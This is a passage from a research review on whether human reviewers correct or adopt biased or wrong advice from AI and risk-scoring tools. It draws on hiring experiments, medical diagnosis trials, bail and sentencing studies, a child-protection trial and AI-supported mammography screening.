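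The results for nationality were less encouraging. The generic models made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair models did not change German professionals' preference for German applicants. This may be because a model that ignores nationality does nothing to counter a reviewer's existing preference. The professionals had also rated nationality as more important than gender, so they may have been less willing to disregard it.

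The evidence for selective adherence is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic models more often when the advice matched their own preferences. But in their main test, people's stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either kind of AI as without AI.

The professionals also had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. They rated the two kinds of model as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them which kind they had. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they check outputs carefully could therefore get a misleading answer.

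### Racially biased advice to online participants

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer adherence. Their 528 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, as the University of Washington also states in its announcement. Some press reports wrongly describe them as recruiters. About 39% said they had a small amount of experience in hiring or managing staff. Each participant received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, whatever they chose.

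Each participant filled vacancies for one or more of 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two of the men were White and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked the fifth man, so in every remaining trial the participant had picked either two White men and one from the other group, or one White man and two from the other group.

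Participants first chose without advice. They then saw three sets of simulated AI recommendations in random order: one even-handed, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either matched the rates at which three real language models preferred White candidates or reversed those rates. The severely biased set recommended candidates from only one racial group. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and how often participants chose two White men.

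| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: choices | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderately pro-White | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately against White | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severely against White | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

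Participants showed no clear racial preference when they received no advice or even-handed advice. When the advice was biased, their choices moved strongly towards the group it favoured, whichever group that was. They noticeably departed from the advice only when the bias was severe, and then in just 10% to 15% of cases or thereabouts.

When 90.4% of choices include two White men, the selection rate works out to 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. With the moderately pro-White advice for high-status jobs, the ratio is 0.71. Both ratios are below the four-fifths threshold, although the same people treated the groups about equally without advice.

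Thinking poorly of the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common racial stereotypes, such as White men in well-paid jobs, but by 49% when the bias went against those stereotypes. People may find a familiar kind of bias easier to notice. The analysis was exploratory, so this finding needs a separate test.

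### Why the two experiments differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | HR and banking professionals | US adults recruited online |
| Pay | Depended on the chosen applicant's results | Fixed |
| Candidates | Differed in education, income and interview score | Four equally qualified men |
| Group membership | Stated, and graded by the generic AI | Implied by names and club memberships |
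| Information about bias | Professionals knew whether the AI used gender and nationality | Participants did not know the study was about bias |
| Strength of bias | Group was one of six factors in the grade | Severe advice recommended only one group |
| Adherence measure | How often people chose the higher-graded applicant | How often people chose a majority from the favoured group |
| Adherence | About 55% | 85% to 91% with severe bias |

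The most important difference is probably the candidates. Wilson and colleagues made their four main candidates equally good, so participants had no reason on the merits to reject the advice, and following it only settled a tie. The professionals in the European experiment saw differences in education and income that gave them reasons, though not very good ones, to disagree with the model.

Pay is a less convincing explanation. The professionals would have earned more by following the advice, so performance pay should have made them follow it more often. But they didn't learn how their choices had turned out, so they couldn't discover that following it would earn them more. Knowing about the bias may have made people more cautious, but professionals who knew that their model was fair didn't follow it more often either.

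The comparison also depends on how the researchers counted choices. The share of choices favouring a group directly measures adherence only when bias is severe, because the advice then always favours the same group. With moderate bias, the advice might favour White candidates for 75 of 100 vacancies and participants might also favour them for 75, but the participants could have agreed with the advice on all 100 vacancies or on as few as 50. Matching totals therefore show that the bias carried over, but not that participants followed each recommendation.

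The less reviewers follow a model's advice, the less its bias affects their choices. If a model always recommended the man over the woman and reviewers agreed 55% of the time, the impact ratio would be 45/55, or 0.82. But de-biasing the model then has less effect too, and if reviewers mostly ignore the advice, their own preferences largely decide the result. When reviewers copy the advice, as most of Wilson and colleagues' participants did, human review does little to stop biased outputs, but a fix to the model carries over to the final choices.

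### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the hiring experiments, the advice was unfair but often not clearly wrong for any one candidate. Medical trials can test whether people catch errors, because researchers know the right diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its answers. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

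Doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed suggestions. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free suggestions and 76.1% with flawed ones.

Many doctors still resisted the errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with correct suggestions, it must have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than the harm of wrong advice. It's also impossible to tell whether the second group did worse than it would have done without AI.

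Doctors were much less vulnerable in a trial of AI-assisted pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 readings in which pathologists saw a model's prediction, which was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 readings (0.6%). Using a strict test, the researchers attributed only 12 of these declines to adopting a wrong prediction, which is 10% of the 120 wrong predictions.

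The two trials differed in how often the advice was wrong and where the errors came from. In Pakistan, the researchers deliberately made half of the suggestions in the flawed group wrong. The pathology model was wrong only 2.3% of the time and made its own mistakes, some of which may have been easy to spot. Pathologists could also check each prediction against the tissue image. Planted errors help measure how people respond to wrong advice, but they exaggerate how often a doctor with an accurate model would receive it.

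AI advice can also correct many more errors than it introduces. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered questions on their own, then saw an AI's answer and its sources, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

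Even so, the doctors in the experiment would probably have done better by copying the AI, whose accuracy works out at about 88% on the 192 questions that three doctors rated. They didn't accept its answers blindly, but they weren't consistently good at telling when to trust it. They switched to the AI's answer only 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

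### Reviewers who are less accurate than the AI

Whether a person working with AI counts as a success depends on what the pair is compared with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of over 100 experiments. It measures differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

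People working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights how much this depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 were considered, so people may have been getting better at working with AI. The successor study, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, makes this less likely. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI such as language models.

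| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second comparison is relevant to an organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to an accurate model. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis included a test of the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. The experiments also include writing and other joint work, so they don't measure human review specifically. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results agree closely with those of the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies, so a major extraction error is less of a concern.

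Three individual medical trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) show the same pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. In the other two, both later, access to AI improved doctors' results, but doctors with AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

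Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes an AI system that diagnosed simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, it diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study compared the AI with doctors working separately and did not test doctors reviewing its diagnoses.

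Still, the figures give an idea of how hard that review would be. In 100 very hard cases, the AI would be wrong in 17. If doctors and the AI make their mistakes independently, the doctor would know the right diagnosis in about 6 of those 17, but would prefer a wrong diagnosis in about 53 of the 83 cases the AI gets right. When the two disagree and one is right, the doctor would therefore be right only about one time in ten.

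If a doctor always overrode the AI when they disagreed, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%, whereas if the doctor overrode it only in the 6 cases where doing so corrected an error, accuracy would rise to 89%. To break even, the doctor would need to be almost nine times as likely to override the AI when right as when wrong, or about 4.5 times as likely on the emergency cases. This condition adapts the one in the section on mathematics to a task with many possible answers.

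Assuming that the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently could overestimate the doctor, since cases the AI gets wrong may be especially hard for people too. Other factors favour the doctor. Recognising a wrong diagnosis can be easier than finding the right one, and a doctor who has doubts can order another test instead of naming an alternative. A doctor on a ward might also notice that a record belongs to another patient, which can't happen in a simulation with correct records.

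The comparison may also understate what medical teams can do. The doctors were generalists, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), and hospitals usually send such hard cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

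*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 292 people made predictions with a recommendation from either an algorithm or another person. Some participants could adjust the recommendation, and they were less likely to do so when it was among the least accurate. This matters because a less accurate reviewer could still be useful if they caught the AI's worst mistakes.

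Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time, and the option to monitor and adjust its recommendations raised its popularity by 7 percentage points. Human review can therefore make people more comfortable with an algorithm while making the decisions less accurate. The study tested a single prediction task and did not include professional reviewers, who may be better at spotting large errors in their own field.

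### Explanations

Organisations often try to improve human review by having the AI explain its output. Explanations seem to make people follow the AI more often, but they don't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

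Doctors can read the sources an AI links to, so links might seem safer. Chanda and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer.

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the AI's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

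When a source seemed to support the AI's answer, doctors corrected more of their wrong answers but also abandoned more of their right ones. Apparent support was a useful signal overall: the AI was right 93% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 66% when none did. The problem was the minority of wrong answers that looked well supported. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 48 decisions involved a doctor who was right and an AI that was wrong, and because the researchers did not randomly assign sources to answers. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more kindly.

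In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its outputs. This is compatible with the other findings because, if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their average score, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. An organisation that introduces explanations to catch errors should therefore measure how often reviewers override wrong outputs, not just their overall accuracy.

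### Training and feedback

In the trial in Pakistan, wrong advice could still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. Every participant had received the training, so the trial did not test whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

Wilson and colleagues tested a much shorter exercise, an implicit association test about race and social status. Some participants took it before choosing candidates and others took it afterwards. According to the abstract, taking the test first can make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who don't fit racial stereotypes. The University of Washington's announcement reports a 13% drop in bias.

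The paper's results are weaker than that. Taking the test first significantly changed the overall relationship between a job's status and the race of the candidates chosen, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The 13% figure is a trend for Black candidates in high-status jobs, with a similar trend for Hispanic candidates. For Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for them in low-status jobs fell by 12.6%.

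The significant result also pools people who received different kinds of advice with those who received none. The test may therefore have changed which candidates people preferred in general without making them better at resisting a biased AI. Their scores on the test did not help to predict their choices, so if the test had an effect, it probably worked by making them think about stereotypes.

Professionals in the European experiment asked for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, and for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Joint Research Centre recommends both, but its experiment tested neither. An earlier study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), gives some reason for caution. It varied how online workers received a risk score, and one version told them the outcome after each prediction. Some versions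 made the workers' predictions more accurate, but workers could not reliably judge the score's accuracy in any version, and their responses to it remained biased.

In real hiring, recruiters would also get feedback only on the people they hired, so they might not learn that some of the women they turned away were qualified.

### Changes to the order and presentation of advice

If reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice, they can't use it as their starting point. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. RisCanvi shows officials an assessment with buttons to confirm or change it, so they never have to record a view of their own. In the experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when participants saw it before making their own judgment.

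Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is therefore one of the better-supported remedies, but it doesn't remove the problem. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues all did this, and they still gave up 17 of 48 right answers when the AI was wrong. Deciding first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to work through every case in full. In some settings, the order may not matter much. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

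Warnings about individual outputs have also worked in a randomised trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors with AI training who diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice was seriously wrong in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The gain is about half the loss from wrong advice in the earlier trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models.

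The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so it gave the doctors new information as well as a reminder to be careful. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the other models' ratings exposing ChatGPT's errors. That benefit would probably be smaller if all the models tended to make the same mistake, as can happen with shared biases in hiring. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

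A more radical change is to divide the task between people and the AI instead of having one check the other. For example, a model could check whether applicants have the required licences while a recruiter judges their interviews. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. But these experiments may also have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the result as an idea for new experiments rather than proof that dividing the work causes the improvement.

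## Field studies of professionals working with algorithms

Laboratory participants see only what a researcher has put on the screen. A judge or social worker often knows more about a case than the algorithm does, and the decision affects a real person. Several large randomised trials have tested how such professionals work with algorithms. In all of them, researchers varied the algorithm's role and people made the final decision, so the trials directly measure what an algorithm adds to people's decisions. To judge human review, however, an organisation needs to know what people add to an algorithm's decisions. Researchers have had to estimate this because none of the trials let an algorithm decide alone.

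### A risk score for child-protection teams

The most encouraging trial took place in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. The county can't visit every family. The teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases, and the other families often never learn that anyone reported them.

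The algorithm estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 records of past reports, and most of its predictive power comes from the family's history with the agency. They left out race, ethnicity and disability, and the algorithm also has no access to the new allegation. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20. A score of 1 means a probability below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14% and a score of 20 means 48%, so the probability more than triples between 15 and 20.

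Teams of about five people, including a supervisor, met each weekday morning. They heard the new report read aloud, and then somebody looked up the score. The team discussed the case until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but didn't require it, and no score triggered an investigation automatically. The teams wrote down the score in 73% of the cases where they had access to it, and may have looked at it in others.

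Grimon and Mills randomised households, which included 4,681 children, and kept a family in its original group if it came up again. The screen showed no score for the control group. They then followed the children through statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment into a "harm index", measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
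|---|---|---|---|
| Injury-related hospital admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |
| Investigated children found to have an injury | 6.0% | +5.1 points (+85%) | below 0.05 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. The 21% fall in injury admissions narrowly misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The result for the harm index is slightly stronger, but the researchers had registered only its six components in advance, not how they combined them. They had not registered the analysis of the worst 1% either.

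Two other results make a real effect more likely. All six components fell, and outcomes didn't improve for the 11% of children in the treatment group whose score was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look it up. However, the trial found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The teams achieved this by choosing better on grounds that the score didn't capture, not by following the score. They investigated about the same share of families with it as without it, and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. When they had the score, the children they decided not to investigate later suffered less harm, and investigators found injuries nearly twice as often on the children they did investigate.

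Grimon and Mills think that the score summarised a family's history and left the team more attention for the new allegation. The discussion notes partly support this. Teams with the score were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or the family's other children, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But the researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have had a similar effect, whatever number it showed.

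### Effects on different groups of children

Among children with below-median risk, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when teams worked without the score. With the score, teams investigated both groups at similar rates. An investigation can be intrusive and frightening for a family, so closing this gap would be a substantial benefit if the result held up elsewhere.

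Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or 170 children. After the researchers divided them by risk and by access to the score, some groups had little more than 20 children. Across all risk levels, investigations of Black children fell by 13 points, but this estimate was imprecise. The researchers found no increase in harm among low-risk Black children, but the group was so small that they could easily have missed an increase.

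The trial's evidence on differences in harm between groups is weaker still. Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had higher harm scores than other children in the control group. Access to the algorithm's score cut these gaps by an estimated 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, but a software command had miscalculated it, and the authors have since corrected the error. They argue that the estimates still make it unlikely that access widened the gaps by ethnicity, gender or income, at least for someone who began with no view either way.

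### The simulated comparison with the algorithm alone

Grimon and Mills also conclude, from a simulation, that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This is the claim that matters most for human review. The researchers could not test it by letting the algorithm decide, because state law requires teams to investigate some allegations whatever the score and forbids them to investigate others.

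The researchers ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation. Where the workers had made the same decision, the outcome was already known. For children whom only the workers had investigated, the researchers assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have selected, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

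Real teams that had the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. That would be a very large effect, since children who entered foster care differed from the others by only about half a standard deviation. However, the difference between the teams and the simulated algorithm was not statistically significant.

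The simulation's estimates of who would be investigated are more convincing than its estimates of harm because they require fewer assumptions. Relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

In the Danish recruiting study described in the first section, results were also best when people and a model worked together. The study ran from April 2023 to July 2025 and was not an experiment, because recruiters chose when to use the model's suggestions.

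Kaya and Bogers also followed candidates through each stage of the process. The table shows women's rate divided by men's.

| How the recruiter found the candidates | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search, after skipping the suggestions | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| From the model's suggestions | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| Own search, after checking the suggestions | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

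In every row, the ratio rises as recruiters look more closely. The most balanced group is the one recruiters found themselves after seeing the model's list. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the list influenced the recruiters' own search. But the mix of jobs might account for about half of the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, going by the rough estimate of 0.03 in the first section.

The better balance does not seem to have made the lists less useful. Candidates were very slightly more likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced. Differences between recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation, so the result was not due to a few unusually fair-minded people. But Jobindex hides names and photos, and recruiters who can see them might behave quite differently.

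### Two randomised trials with judges

US judges decide soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant without a deposit or to demand cash bail. Dozens of jurisdictions give them the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offence. The assessment uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Each jurisdiction converts the scores into a recommendation.

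Researchers have tested the tool in two trials that randomised whether the judge saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge held the hearings. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The Utah judges decided without a hearing, using the charges, the police officer's statement and any criminal records they looked up.

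Both papers show how often judges agreed with the recommendation, including cases where they never saw it.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed, tool hidden | Judge agreed, tool shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release without cash bail | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County: cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Utah: release without cash bail | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: no such release | 85% | 84% |

The tool increased judges' agreement with its recommendations by about 6 percentage points overall in both Dane County and Utah. The increase was about 8 points for the kind of recommendation judges were least inclined to follow. In Dane County, this meant more cash bail for people the tool rated as risky, and in Utah it meant more releases.

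A court can't observe what a person would have done if the judge had released them, so mistakes are difficult to count. The Dane County researchers used the randomisation to compare the number of mistakes with and without the tool. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom 800 would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows that the number is 800, but it should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the tool and 620 with it, the judge has unnecessarily demanded bail from 200 people without the tool and 180 with it. The difference is 20, and it would still be 20 if the total were 850.

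By this method, showing the tool to the Dane County judge did not change the rate of wrong decisions. The researchers also calculated that the tool alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent offences, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results. Human review therefore appears to have helped in this court, though the finding concerns only one judge and a simple tool.

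An early analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the tool led to fewer unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and to stricter ones for men it rated as risky. This would widen an existing difference between the sexes. The tool had little effect on racial differences.

In Utah, the tool had a clearer effect on what happened to defendants. The paper's figures imply that judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't see the tool and 23.6% when they did, a difference far larger than chance would produce. About 250 people avoided cash bail as a result. The figures also imply two-year rearrest rates of 16.3% without the tool and 17.1% with it. This difference could easily be due to chance, although a rise of about 2 percentage points is also consistent with the data.

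Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They count Dane County as the only randomised trial, so their conclusion doesn't take the Utah figures into account. They also report much larger expected effects from a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in which an algorithm that made bail decisions alone could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. That algorithm was more elaborate than the Public Safety Assessment, and its simulated effects didn't depend on judges following its advice.

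### When judges' overrides helped and when they hurt

Other studies of judges rely on a change in the law or on the random assignment of cases to judges, because they could not randomise access to a tool. Their results are less certain than a trial's, but they cover more judges and examine overrides in more detail.

In Kentucky, a reform used risk scores to set a recommended bail decision, which judges could override. Albright found that judges adhered to the recommendations selectively, overriding them in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise this result in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* as showing that discretion increased the racial gap in pretrial detention.

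Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendation implied.

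Many people would consider youth a good reason for mercy, but race is an indefensible reason for a longer sentence. The Virginia judges also used the score less over time, which is the opposite of what would be expected from automation bias.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a tentative simulation suggests that if judges had consistently followed Virginia's tool, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. By departing from the tool, judges therefore probably sent some defendants to prison who would otherwise have avoided it, but they may have made the public slightly safer.

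Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared the overrides of 62 bail judges with the algorithm's recommendations. About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, according to their 2023 working paper. Most judges would have predicted misconduct more accurately by following the recommendation. An average over all judges would have hidden the minority whose overrides were useful.

### Information that only the reviewer has

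Angelova and colleagues also examined whether the better judges succeeded because they had information that the algorithm lacked. They collected additional facts from case files, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant lived in another state. These facts helped predict the decisions of judges who beat the algorithm, but not those of judges who did worse.

The better judges were much less likely to release defendants in cases involving aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether a person will miss court or offend. Much of the harm from these poor overrides therefore fell on defendants from other states. Both groups had extra information, but only the better judges seem to have picked out what was relevant. The researchers treat this as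 suggestive because the study included so few judges.

Research in other agencies is more favourable to reviewers. In the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, child-welfare screeners followed a score less often when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Lee and colleagues describe a later study by Cheng and colleagues of a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The algorithm alone would have selected Black and white children for investigation at rates 20 points apart. Workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

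Neither finding shows that the children were safer as a result. The gap can shrink because of good judgment about individual families or a general reluctance to investigate Black families, and it is impossible to tell which from selection rates. The Colorado trial is more informative because it includes hospital records.

In a study at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that advisers used information outside the algorithm for about two-thirds of the students they chose to help. This indicates that much of a professional's work can depend on information a model doesn't have, although using that information doesn't guarantee the right choice.

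### Admissions officers and two conflicting scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether experts follow a score just because they see it. They worked with a highly selective US university that gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 predicting each applicant's chance of admission. They built two models that were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants.

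The officers saw one model's score for each applicant, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare the effects of a higher and a lower score without making up a misleading one. Among applicants whose scores differed between models, the university admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant.

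The researchers conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. That is reasonable in absolute terms, since the data rule out an effect much above 1 percentage point. But so few people got in that a 1-point increase, which the experiment can't rule out, would have raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The effect of the higher score also doesn't change steadily as the disagreement between the models grows. The higher score raised admissions by about 2.4 points where the models differed by three steps, but lowered them by about 4.3 points where they differed by five. These figures are recalculated from the paper's admission rates because one part of its table has the signs reversed. If officers had followed the score, larger disagreements would have produced larger increases, so this variation is probably mostly chance.

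This setting differed greatly from the laboratory experiment in which participants copied biased hiring advice. The officers were experienced, had essays and recommendation letters to read, and knew that the score was a rough guide to which files deserved attention. The university did not use it as a cut-off at any stage. Lee and colleagues point out that officers may have ignored the score, or used it but discounted small differences. If they ignored it, the score was harmless mainly because it did not affect their decisions, so it did not help them either.

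The experiment also tested only the choice between two similar models. If both had learned the same prejudice from past admissions, comparing them would not have revealed it. The result also doesn't show that the officers would have corrected the prejudice.

### AI-supported mammography screening

The largest of these trials, MASAI, randomised more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Kristina Lång's team published the two-year outcomes in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, but radiologists decided whom to call back.

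| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women wrongly called back | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appear between screenings are the most important outcome, because they include the ones that radiologists missed and tend to be more dangerous. The trial was designed to show that AI support would not increase these cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but with 82 cancers against 93, the difference could be chance.

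AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers were probably slow-growing ones that radiologists found early, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

The trial did not record ethnicity, so it can't show whether all groups benefited equally. It also had no group in which the software decided alone, and its results come from one screening site with fairly experienced radiologists. It does show that a hospital can reduce human review substantially without finding fewer cancers, if it directs the second reader to the riskiest images. A similar division of work looked promising in the laboratory research.

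### Conditions the successes share

The successful cases share several features, and the researchers often credit these features for the results. The trials randomised access to a tool, the choice of score or a whole way of working, but none randomised the features themselves.

| Possible condition | Evidence for it | Did a trial test it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have information the tool lacks | Child-protection teams made better choices without following the score | No |
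| Reviewers have enough time | Jobindex lists became more balanced as recruiters looked more closely | No |
| Reviewers are free to disagree | The tool alone would have done worse than the judge in Dane County | No; the comparison is a calculation |
| Reviewers discuss cases as a group | Larger child-protection teams narrowed some gaps by more | No; team size varied from day to day |
| Review concentrates on risky cases | MASAI found more cancers with fewer readings | Only as part of a package |

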